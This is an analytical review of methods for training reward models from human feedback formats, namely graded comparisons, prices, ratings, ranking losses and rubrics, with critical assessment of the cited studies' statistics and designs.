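Three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained as reward models on two datasets with seven-level labels, and each was scored on two benchmarks. Across the twelve results, ordinal regression with mirrored thresholds averaged 71.1%, compared with 69.4% for scaling, 69.1% for margins and 66.8% for soft labels. The lead of about two points is encouraging but tentative, because at least one of the three older methods beat ordinal regression in five of the twelve cases and every result comes from a single random seed.

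The ordinal model made 35% fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a result that doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. Afsharrad and colleagues also conclude that its errors are much less severe, because when it put the wrong response ahead, it did so by 0.5 on average, compared with 3.8 for the Bradley–Terry model. That conclusion is harder to accept. The penalty on thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, so a gap of 0.5 may represent as much confidence as a larger gap in the Bradley–Terry model.

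It predicted the grades themselves moderately well. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time, while fitting thresholds to a finished reward model gave at most 16.1% and 48.7%. The method was also robust to differences in how annotators use the scale. Shifting labels by one level barely changed the benchmark scores, probably because the thresholds can shift too.

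### Whether people's grades add information

A better loss is useful only if the grades contain information that the choices don't. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested this on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as slight or clear.

One method ranks comparisons by strength within groups, for example by putting one annotator's clear preferences above that person's slight ones. The reward model then learns to give stronger comparisons larger reward differences, using the Plackett–Luce formula with these differences in place of the rewards. The method also adds an item with a fixed score of 0 to the bottom of every ranking, which trains the model to give the preferred response the higher reward. When each group contains only one annotator's comparisons, it doesn't matter if some annotators say "clear" more readily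 than others.

Over 30 runs, using the stated strength of preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Ranking the pairs by how much the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points, and the method then needed about 30% fewer pairs to match Bradley–Terry. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in other fields.

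This is the most direct test of human grades, and its result is discouraging. It used only two grades, however, so a finer scale might do better. Agreement is a better signal here, but to measure it, a developer who now collects one judgement per pair would have to collect several.

### Sliders

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people answer with a slider. The answer runs from −1, a strong preference for path Q, to 1, a strong preference for path P, with 0 for no preference. In their model of a user without errors,

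slider answer = [r(P) − r(Q)] / β, cut off at −1 and 1

where β is the reward difference at which that user pushes the slider to the end. The method estimates β along with the reward, and allows for random error in where people put the slider.

The reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose P is better than Q by 2 on speed and worse by 1 on safety. If the user chooses P, the robot learns that 2 × (speed weight) − (safety weight) is at least zero, which rules out some possible weights. If the user instead puts the slider at 0.5, and does so without error, the robot learns that the same expression equals β/2, which is an equation rather than an inequality.

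In a driving simulation, simulated users answered 20 questions with either the slider or three options, one of which was "about equal". On a measure where 1 means the learned weights match the true weights perfectly, the slider scored 0.86 and the three options scored 0.77 when the robot chose questions to be informative. When it chose questions at random, the scores were 0.75 and 0.64.

The researchers then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot learned how each person wanted a drink served. The slider produced better predictions of people's further answers, but people didn't like the resulting behaviour significantly more. Participants also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. Their answers were noisy too, and the researchers set the random error at 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulation.

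A slider also has no fixed unit, so an answer of 0.5 to two different questions represents the same improvement only if the person uses the slider the same way both times. And all improvements large enough to reach the end of the slider get the same answer.

### Why order alone can pick the wrong model

Whitfill and Slocum argue that training needs a unit that means the same thing on every prompt. They prove that no method that uses only ordinal answers can always select the model a developer would most prefer. The argument has four premises:

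1. The developer has preferences between whole models, and a model's overall value is the sum of its values on each prompt.
2. Training can reach only some models, and none of these need be best on every prompt.
3. An ordinal answer records only which of two responses to the same prompt is better.
4. Two developers can agree on every such answer and still weigh the prompts differently.

By the third and fourth premises, the two developers would collect identical datasets, so a method that learns from them selects the same model for both. If the developers prefer different models, the method has to be wrong for one of them.

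In an invented case with three prompts, model A gives the right dose for a medicine where model B gives a dangerous one. Model B writes a slightly better cover letter and poem.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference to a health service | Value of the difference to a writing app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine dose | A | 100 | 1 |
| Cover letter | B | 0.2 | 2 |
| Poem | B | 0.2 | 2 |
| Overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 3 |

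The app's developer might value the first prompt so little because the app's users almost never ask about medicines. Both developers record one win for A and two for B, so a method that counts wins picks B for both. That suits the app but is a very bad choice for the health service.

The second premise matters most in practice. If one model could give the best response to every prompt, ordinal answers would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. This is consistent with training trading worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others, though some of the increases could be ordinary fluctuation or overfitting.

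In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove a stronger result than the theorem, which doesn't establish how often ordinal methods go wrong or by how much. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies, and training as learning which strategy to use for which query. Because the model can't tell all queries apart, it must use the same strategy for many of them. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, there is always some goal for which the trained model falls short of the best model by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies.

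Their simplest example has three queries and a model that must use one strategy for all of them. These numbers fit it:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total value | Pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Standard RLHF favours A, which wins the most comparisons, although C is worth more in total but never comes first on any query. Zhao and colleagues think that careful reasoning is often like C, because checking one's work helps across many problems but seems unnecessary when the answer was right anyway. In their test on 50 questions, a language model standing in for an annotator usually preferred a correct answer without backtracking to an equally correct one with it.

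### The Bradley–Terry reply

Defenders of ordinary comparisons can answer that people don't always make the same choice, and the Bradley–Terry model infers reward differences from how often they choose each response. These differences have a common unit, so they can be used to settle trade-offs between prompts. The theorem doesn't exclude this, because it assumes error-free labels. If the errors are random and have exactly the form the model assumes, ordinal comparisons with enough data do show how strongly people prefer one response to another.

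Whitfill and Slocum mainly answer that agreement is a poor measure of importance, as the spelling mistake and the dangerous medical advice show. There is no good reply to this objection within the Bradley–Terry model, because agreement is its only source of information about importance.

They also say their own data contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the values that people put on improvements don't follow a logistic distribution. But the model only makes an assumption about random error within a pair. It doesn't restrict how reward differences vary from one pair to the next, so this evidence doesn't count against it.

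Zhao and colleagues add that a developer would need to know the relationship between errors and strength in advance, and can't normally check it. The exact form of that relationship matters. If the chance of choosing A is r(A) / [r(A) + r(B)], the linear formula that LiRE uses, then A is chosen 67% of the time whether A and B are worth 2 and 1 or 0.02 and 0.01. A developer can learn the ratio within each query from these frequencies, but not which query matters more, and Zhao and colleagues prove that training can again go badly wrong.

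### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum use money as the common unit. Five people, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, stated the most they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 pairs from two public datasets. They reported that stating a price added roughly 6–10% to the time per label. The worse response in one high-priced pair was just a spreadsheet error message, while both responses in a low-priced pair were accurate and one was a little more informative.

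The first experiment tested the theorem's central claim on a small scale. Each labeler compared and priced the responses of two models that differed on only three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used DPO for the comparisons and a squared-error version of it for the prices.

| Method | Picked the preferred model, all 401 cases | Picked the preferred model, 48 cases of disagreement |
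|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Prices | 90.3% | 91.7% |

The percentages in the last column add up to more than 100 because both methods count as correct when the labeler is indifferent, which apparently happened in 12 of the 48 cases. In the other 36, prices were correct 32 times and choices 4 times.

Prices clearly helped, but choices alone were enough in five cases out of six. The test also favoured prices, because the same people gave both the prices and the overall verdicts. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it looked promising. That makes an inflated result more likely.

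The second experiment used simulated feedback to train a 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model supplied either the exact difference in reward between two responses or only its sign. Training on exact differences gave 50% more reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on signs did after 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that prices would be worth collecting even if they could collect only a tenth as many prices as simple preferences. The step counts support a ratio of about a seventh, and only for prices without any human error.

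For the third experiment, they trained the same kind of model on the real prices.

| Measure | Choices only (%) | Prices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| The same, only differences in substance | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| The same, only differences in style | 66.7 | 55.6 |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

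This pattern would be expected if prices direct training towards important differences, with somewhat worse results on style. But both methods were close to guessing on the first measure and worse than guessing on substance. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose by only 2.1 points, though this was an increase of more than half. The paper gives no error bars for any of these figures. Changing the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model changed the first measure to 50% and 65%. Because the results are so sensitive to this one setting, the experiment is weak evidence for using prices.

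### What a stated price measures

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that one could always identify the best model with enough prices. Their proof assumes that a price equals the difference in value, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The labelers named prices but never paid them, though Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. Overstating every price by the same factor does no harm, because only the ratios matter. The ratios would be distorted if people overstated prices more for some kinds of improvement than for others. For example, someone might easily name a high price for safe medical advice because it seems the responsible answer.

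Five dollars also means more to a student than to a surgeon, so prices from different labelers aren't directly comparable. The researchers correct for this by dividing each labeler's prices by their standard deviation. This removes differences due to income, but also any real difference in how much people care, and it assumes that each labeler saw a similar mix of important and trivial pairs. For part of the data, some labelers stated values relative to a reference improvement instead of in money.

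It's also unclear whose value the price should represent. The theorem is about the developer's preferences, but the labelers stated what an improvement was worth to them. A labeler with no interest in medicine may offer little for a correct dose that could save a user's life.

Finally, the study had only five labelers. Each training example came from just one of them, and their answers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set. A larger study would need to check whether different people assign similar relative prices to the same improvements.

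A developer may need only a few cardinal answers, which indicate how much better one response is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory in which adding a small number of these answers to complete rankings keeps the loss within a constant factor. They suggest that annotators could flag especially poor responses or state how strong a few of their preferences are, but do not say how to calibrate such answers.

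## Ratings of one item at a time

A rating is a judgement of one item by itself on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5 or "bad", "neutral" and "good". A graded comparison can also produce a number, but that number describes the gap between two items. "A is slightly better than B" could describe two excellent answers or two terrible ones. Ratings of 2 out of 5 for A and 1 for B show both that A is better and that the two answers are poor.

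Ratings also imply an order between items that nobody has compared directly. If an annotator rates 100 items and the ratings are spread evenly over five classes, any two items from different classes form an ordered pair. This gives 4,000 ordered pairs, while 100 pairwise comparisons give only 100. But the 4,000 pairs come from only 100 judgements, and they are reliable only if the annotator used the scale consistently.

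### Regression on the number

The simplest method trains the reward model to predict the rating itself, usually by squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)²

If the model scores a response 2.2 and the annotator rated it 3, the squared-error loss is 0.64. Training raises the score only until it reaches 3, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing the two scores in a pair apart. If three people rate the same response 4, 4 and 1, the best-fitting score is their average, 3, though none of them gave that rating.

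A regression model's scores keep the meaning of the rating scale it was trained on. On HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4, a 4 means perfectly helpful for any prompt, so developers can use a fixed cutoff to drop weak responses from a training set. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that Bradley–Terry scores don't allow this. Their best Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

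Regression with squared error treats all the steps on the rating scale as equal, which annotators may not intend. It also can't separate the quality of a response from the annotator's habits. If a strict annotator rates the legal answers and a lenient one rates the poems, the model learns to score poems higher than legal answers. A comparison between two responses to the same prompt avoids this problem, because the annotator's strictness applies equally to both.

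### Sorting returns into classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use only the order of the classes and the number of items in each. Their reward model scores every step of a trajectory. The sum of these scores, with later steps counting slightly less, is the trajectory's return. The method rescales the predicted returns so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, then divides this range into one interval per class. With boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁ and so on up to B_n = 1, a trajectory with a rescaled return R gets the rating i with probability

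P(class i) = exp(−k (R − B_i)(R − B_{i+1})) / [sum of the same expression over all classes]

The constant k sets how closely the ratings should follow the return. The product in the exponent is negative only when R lies between the two boundaries, so the most likely class is the one whose interval contains R. Suppose the boundaries for "bad", "neutral" and "good" are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and k is 30. A trajectory with a return of 0.6 has an 89% chance of the rating "neutral" and an 11% chance of "good". If the annotator rated it "good", the cross-entropy loss is 2.2, and training raises the return.

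The method sets the boundaries to match how many trajectories the annotator gave each rating. If someone rates three of ten trajectories bad, four neutral and three good, the first boundary goes halfway between the third- and fourth-lowest predicted returns, so that three trajectories fall below it. This adjusts for strict and lenient annotators, provided the method sets boundaries for each annotator separately.

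The best number of classes varied between tasks. With simulated feedback, using more classes improved the performance of a walking robot but worsened that of a four-legged one. When one of the researchers rated clips of a running robot, scales with three to seven classes worked better than scales with two or eight, though this test had only three runs per scale.

### Ranking one trajectory from each class

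Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) introduced in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, does without boundaries. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw one trajectory at random from each rating class.
2. Predict the return of each.
3. Rank them by predicted return, with 0 for the lowest.
4. Penalise the squared difference between each rank and the annotator's class.

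For n classes, the loss is

loss = (1/n) × sum of (predicted rank − class)²

Suppose the annotator puts three trajectories in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The model ranks the best trajectory correctly but swaps the other two, so the loss is [(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 = 2/3. If it reversed the whole order, the loss would be 8/3.

Ordinary ranks don't work for training a neural network, because a small change in the returns usually leaves them unchanged. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, a smooth approximation that changes even when the returns change only slightly.

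Kharyal and colleagues object that White and colleagues' loss pulls trajectories in a class towards the middle of its interval, even when their true returns differ. This is roughly right for the middle classes, but in the lowest and highest classes the loss pushes returns towards the ends of the range, because the R² terms cancel and the probability of "good" keeps rising until R reaches 1. The objection still holds, because in both cases the loss favours particular returns that the annotator never specified, whereas R4 leaves returns within a class free to vary.

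R4 also has a guarantee under three assumptions: the annotator makes no mistakes, so each class covers its own range of true returns; the reward model can represent the true reward; and the soft ranks equal the real ones. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption to allow small errors (less than 0.39 of a rank with five classes). Under these assumptions, the rewards that minimise R4's loss are exactly those that give every trajectory in a higher class a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. The true reward is always among them, and no method could narrow the set further without assuming more.

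The guarantee covers only the order of the classes, not the size of the steps between them.

Real ratings contain mistakes, which Kharyal and colleagues analyse separately. With such ratings, the loss is lowest when a trajectory's predicted rank equals its average rating, so R4 still learns the right order if better trajectories get higher ratings on average. This analysis doesn't account for the way R4 draws its trajectories, which can magnify a mistake. If a class contains only one trajectory, that trajectory appears in every draw, so one wrong rating affects every training step. Some people in their study left classes with only one trajectory.

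### How well R4 works

The main test used six simulated robot tasks and feedback computed from the known reward. The researchers compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons (PEBBLE, SURF and QPA). The table gives the average return at the end of training.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues' method | Best of the three comparison methods |
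|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 learned faster than all four alternatives in three of the six tasks and reached higher final returns in four. Their tables support the count for final returns, but at their own significance threshold (p < 0.0125), R4 learned faster than every alternative only on the humanoid task.

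The p-values for the final returns also look too small. On the walking task, R4 scored 737 with a standard deviation of 173, and QPA scored 627 with a standard deviation of 199. With five runs each, that difference would have a p-value of about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. The calculation seems to treat many episodes from the same run as independent samples. R4's lead on the humanoid task is too large for this error to matter, but its lead over QPA in walking could easily be chance.

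The simulated ratings were also unusually informative. For the walking task, the program sorted early trajectories into 16 classes and later ones into 10, without errors. A rating with 16 classes can carry four bits, compared with one bit for a pairwise comparison. Every method received the same number of answers, but the human effort needed to give them may not be equal. The experiment therefore shows that R4 makes good use of fine-grained, accurate ratings, but people may not be able to supply them.

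Kharyal and colleagues tested robustness by moving a share of the simulated ratings up or down by one class. On a pendulum task, R4 with 80% of the ratings moved did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10% moved.

Eight people then rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose their own scales and used 4 to 12 classes. The researchers trained separate reward models for each person, using 100 of that person's ratings. On the hopping task, the policies averaged a return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White and colleagues' method. R4 also did better on the reaching task, where its results were only slightly worse than with simulated ratings. Both methods used the same labels, so the difference between them comes from the loss function.

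Participants often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people value things the known reward leaves out, but participants could also have rated inconsistently, and the study's results fit either explanation.

The participants reported an average workload of 2.05 out of 7, though the first three didn't fill in the survey. Nobody in the study made pairwise comparisons, so the low figure doesn't show that rating is easier than comparing. Most participants also had a background in computing or AI.

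### Do people compare better than they score?

Developers originally chose comparisons because they expected people to compare items more consistently than they score them. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this expectation with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In each task, some of the 100 participants gave a number for each question, and the others saw the questions in pairs and chose the one with the larger answer. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons to count errors the same way for both groups.

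| Task | Errors, comparing (%) | Errors, scoring (%) | Time, comparing (s) | Time, scoring (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29 | 31 | 251 | 342 |
| Areas of circles | 6 | 18 | 98 | 181 |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40 | 46 | 144 | 525 |
| Ages from photographs | 13 | 17 | 31 | 70 |
| Distances between cities | 17 | 46 | 84 | 305 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20 | 31 | 66 | 134 |
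| Relevance of search results | 22 | 27 | 105 | 185 |

Comparing two items was more accurate and faster than scoring them in every task. Two scores always imply a comparison, but *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that concluding from this that scores contain at least as much information assumes the same kind of random error in both types of answer. People apparently don't compare two things by first scoring each of them.

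The case is weaker for the kind of judgement that reward models need. The largest gap comes from distances between cities, where participants had to produce an actual figure. Rating taglines and search results is much closer to rating a chatbot's answers, and the gaps there were only 2 and 5 percentage points. (These two tasks have no correct answers, so their error rates measure how often participants disagreed.)

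The times cover the whole task. If each question appeared in only one pair, people who compared gave half as many answers as people who scored. In that case, a single score took less time than a single comparison for taglines, circles and search results.

White and colleagues found that rating was faster than comparing. Twenty people spent 30 minutes rating clips of one to two seconds and 30 minutes comparing them, in random order. They made 14.0 ratings a minute and 8.7 comparisons. They found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. Policies learned from ratings were about as good as those learned from comparisons, or better. But the rating scale had only two classes, which makes rating about as easy as it can be. Each comparison also involves two clips, so people got through more clips per minute when comparing, about 17.

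The two studies suggest that whether rating one item is easier than comparing two depends on the task. People can quickly say whether a robot is running well, but choosing between two nearly identical runs can take much longer. Estimating a number on a scale of 0 to 100 is harder than either.

### How much noise is too much

A score can carry more information than a comparison even if it contains more errors, so Shah and colleagues asked when the lower noise of comparisons outweighs this advantage. In their model, every item has a true quality, and a score is that quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison reports the sign of the difference between two items' qualities after adding a random error with standard deviation σ_o. This model of comparisons is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry.

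Suppose people give n answers about d items, spread evenly. For scores, the smallest worst-case squared error per item that any method can guarantee is

d σ_c² / n

For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008 κ × d σ_o² / n and (5 / κ²) × d σ_o² / n

where κ is at most 0.25 and shrinks as the range of qualities grows relative to the noise. Both errors fall in proportion to the number of answers. Once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, collecting more data therefore doesn't change which method is better. Only the noise matters, and comparisons win if theirs is low enough.

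The theorem doesn't settle which method is better for a wide range of noise levels. Because κ is at most 0.25, the theorem guarantees that comparisons are better only if their error variance is less than one eightieth of the variance for scores. It guarantees that scores are better only if their variance is less than one five-thousandth of the variance for comparisons. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend collecting a few answers of each kind on questions with known answers and measuring the noise. This advice is good but hard to follow for essays or poems.

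They also estimated the true values in three tasks from the answers of five people at a time. For distances, comparisons had about half the squared error of scores (0.168 against 0.330). Their advantage was smaller for pitch. For spelling mistakes, the two were effectively tied, with an error of 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

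### When ratings and comparisons disagree

The choice of format matters because ratings and pairwise comparisons often lead to different preferences. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise comparisons for the same responses, from people and from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. The preferences from the two formats differed on 59.4% of the pairs for people and 58% for the model.

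| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6 | 42.0 |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0 | 49.1 |
| Opposite winners | 14.2 | 8.9 |

Most disagreements involve a tie in only one format, as expected when two similar responses both get a 5. Reversals are much rarer, but they make up about a third of the human cases in which both formats produced a winner.

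Bansal and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to people valuing different things in the two formats. In one example, the people who compared responses preferred one because it was dense, while those who rated it marked it down for that. But people also disagree within one format. One person's comparisons matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half a match. By the same count, the human ratings and comparisons in the table agree 63% of the time, so the format may add little to the disagreement that already exists between people.

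The evaluation format also affected how well the trained systems seemed to do. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison model's gain was 4.3 points and the rating model's was 5.0. That last difference is too small to mean much, but the comparison model's advantage clearly disappeared. A developer who tests only with comparisons could overestimate the benefit of training on them.

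### A matched test on language models

Earlier comparisons of regression and Bradley–Terry models usually used different data for each, so a difference in results could have come from either the method or the data. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, then said which response was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. The researchers trained reward models based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench.

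| Reward model | Learned from | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | Ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry | Comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, grade used as margin | Graded comparisons | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss scaled by grade | Graded comparisons | 92.7 |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | Both | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley–Terry model performed almost equally well. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the answers. The results only partly support this, because scaling the loss by the grade raised the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy by 1.2 points, but using the grade as a margin made no difference.

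These differences are small and call for some caution. RewardBench has about 3,000 test pairs, so chance alone can move a score of 93% by about half a point. The researchers also saved several versions of each model and reported the one that scored best on RewardBench itself. The match was also imperfect, because they discarded about a third of the comparisons as inconsistent or too close, leaving 6,766 pairs for training.

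The combined model gives some evidence that comparisons contain information that ratings lack. Training the regression model further on the comparisons raised its accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%. Training it further on pairs built from the ratings gave 92.9%, so the extra training alone didn't help.

These results date from October 2024, when a refined version of the combined model scored 94.1% on RewardBench and ranked first of more than 140 models. They are still useful for comparing methods, but not for judging how accurate reward models are now. R4's results are much newer, but they come from simulated robots, where one person can judge a clip in seconds.

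### Drift, differences between raters and crowding

An annotator's standards can change over time. A clip of a robot taking three steps before falling may look good early in training and bad a week later. If the early rating stays in the dataset, the reward model learns to score that clip above a better one that the annotator later rated neutral. White and colleagues name fatigue and fading attention as further causes of inconsistency, but they don't measure them. Showing annotators some old clips again would be a simple way to check whether their ratings change.

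R4 adjusts its classes to accommodate changing standards. Its simulated annotator starts with fine distinctions among poor trajectories and merges those classes once better behaviour appears. In the study with people, participants could give a rating below their previous minimum if they saw something worse. This helps when the existing scale has no room for a new trajectory, but it doesn't correct earlier ratings that no longer reflect the annotator's view.

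Scales also differ between people. A 3 is the top rating for someone who numbers four classes from 0 to 3, but a low one for someone who uses twelve classes. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate model for each person, but that isn't practical for a chatbot with thousands of annotators. Correcting each person's scores for strictness can make them worse when that person has rated only a few items. The organisers of a 2012 machine-learning conference tried this with their reviewers' scores and found that it generally did harm.

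Many researchers have concluded that only the order of each person's scores is worth keeping. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that this is wrong, even if every reviewer distorts the scale in an unknown way. They consider two reviewers who each score one of two items, assigned at random. The order of each reviewer's scores is useless here, because each has only one score, so a method that relies on order can only guess. Their method picks the item with the higher score with probability

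(1 + w) / 2

where w grows with the gap between the scores, for example w = gap / (1 + gap).

Suppose item A is better than item B. A lenient reviewer would give A 0.9 and B 0.7, and a strict one would give A 0.3 and B 0.1. If the lenient reviewer rates A and the strict one rates B, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the method picks A 72% of the time. If they swap items, A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.7, and the method picks A 36% of the time. When both assignments are equally likely, the method is right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for always picking the higher score. The method does better because it favors the higher score more strongly when the gap is larger, and the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer rates the better item.

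An advantage of four percentage points is too small to change how anyone trains a reward model, but it shows that scores can contain usable information beyond their order. Wang and Shah limit the claim to careful work such as peer review. They note that in quick online tasks, people's scores may not match their own rankings, and rankings are often faster to collect.

Ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above the midpoint, and people often gave a perfect 7. In HelpSteer2, the average rating for coherence was 3.64 out of 4. As models improve, more of their responses get the top rating, and ratings can't be used to tell which of those responses is best.

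Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. They take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer distinctions than ratings. Some of this consistency could be chance, however, because annotators had to pick a winner and the researchers kept only the annotators' three most similar answers for each pair. If three people choose at random which response is "slightly better", all three agree 25% of the time. If five people do so, at least three always agree, so keeping the three most similar answers always produces an apparently consistent winner.

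A longer scale gives annotators more room to distinguish among highly rated items, and letting them add classes as they go, as in the R4 study, gives them even more. But the more freely each person extends the scale, the harder it is to combine their ratings with other people's.

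## Checklists and separate scores for each criterion

A rubric is a list of written criteria that an annotator checks a response against, one at a time. This shows what was wrong with the response, which a single rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't. The annotator is usually a language model, called the judge. HelpSteer's ratings for correctness, coherence and so on are similar but simpler, because they use the same five attributes for every prompt, while most rubrics are now written for a single prompt. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey of rubric-based reward models, traces the idea to school marking, where separate criteria keep an examiner's overall impression from influencing every score.

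### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, described what has become the standard procedure. They applied it to about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts:

1. A language model reads the prompt and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.
2. The policy produces 16 responses to the prompt.
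3. A judge model checks every response against every criterion and answers yes or no.
4. A formula turns the answers into one reward per response, and the policy trains on it with GRPO.

The usual formula is a normalised weighted sum:

reward = [ sum over criteria j of w_j × c_j ] / [ sum over criteria j of w_j ]

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 however many criteria the rubric has. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula gives the right-or-wrong reward that developers use for maths.

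Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded so that a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake. Here is an invented rubric with these weights for scoring responses to a parent who writes that their baby has a fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
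| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks how old the baby is | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Mentions fluids | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions light clothing | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions rest | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.52 | 0.70 |

B wins easily, although it leaves out what the parent most needs to know. A would win only if the essential criterion had a weight above 1.6, and the method gives developers no reason to choose a weight that high over 1.0. A gate on the essential criterion would also fix this case, but it would have the usual drawbacks of gates.

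Developers can avoid choosing weights by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. The overall score did better in their tests, but developers cannot see how much each criterion counted.

Once the weights are fixed, the criterion labels determine which response is preferred, but the labels can't be recovered from the preference alone. Each response in the example has 64 possible sets of answers, so there are 4,096 combinations for the pair, and B wins in 1,868 of them. Someone who learns only that B won can't tell which of those 1,868 combinations occurred. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point against pairwise judging in general in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They also added up a small judge's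 criterion labels to rank pairs of responses. Excluding ties, these preferences matched GPT-4o's on 92% of pairs in one dataset and 89% in another.

### What a rubric adds to a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues report that using rubrics gave relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The baseline was a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric or a reference answer, whereas the rubric's author had seen a reference answer. A smaller experiment, with 3,500 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

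| What the judge uses to give a score from 1 to 10 | No reference answer (%) | Reference answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 | 31.7 |
| The response and a model-written rubric | 32.0 | 35.9 |

In the rubric row, the model that wrote the rubric saw the reference answer. The rubric and the reference answer each add about 8 points alone, and together they add 12. A developer who already has good reference answers should therefore expect a rubric to add about 4 points, half of what it adds alone. The weakest rubric method scored 32.0% and ratings with a reference answer scored 31.7%, which is effectively a tie, although Gunjal and colleagues write that the rubric method was significantly better.

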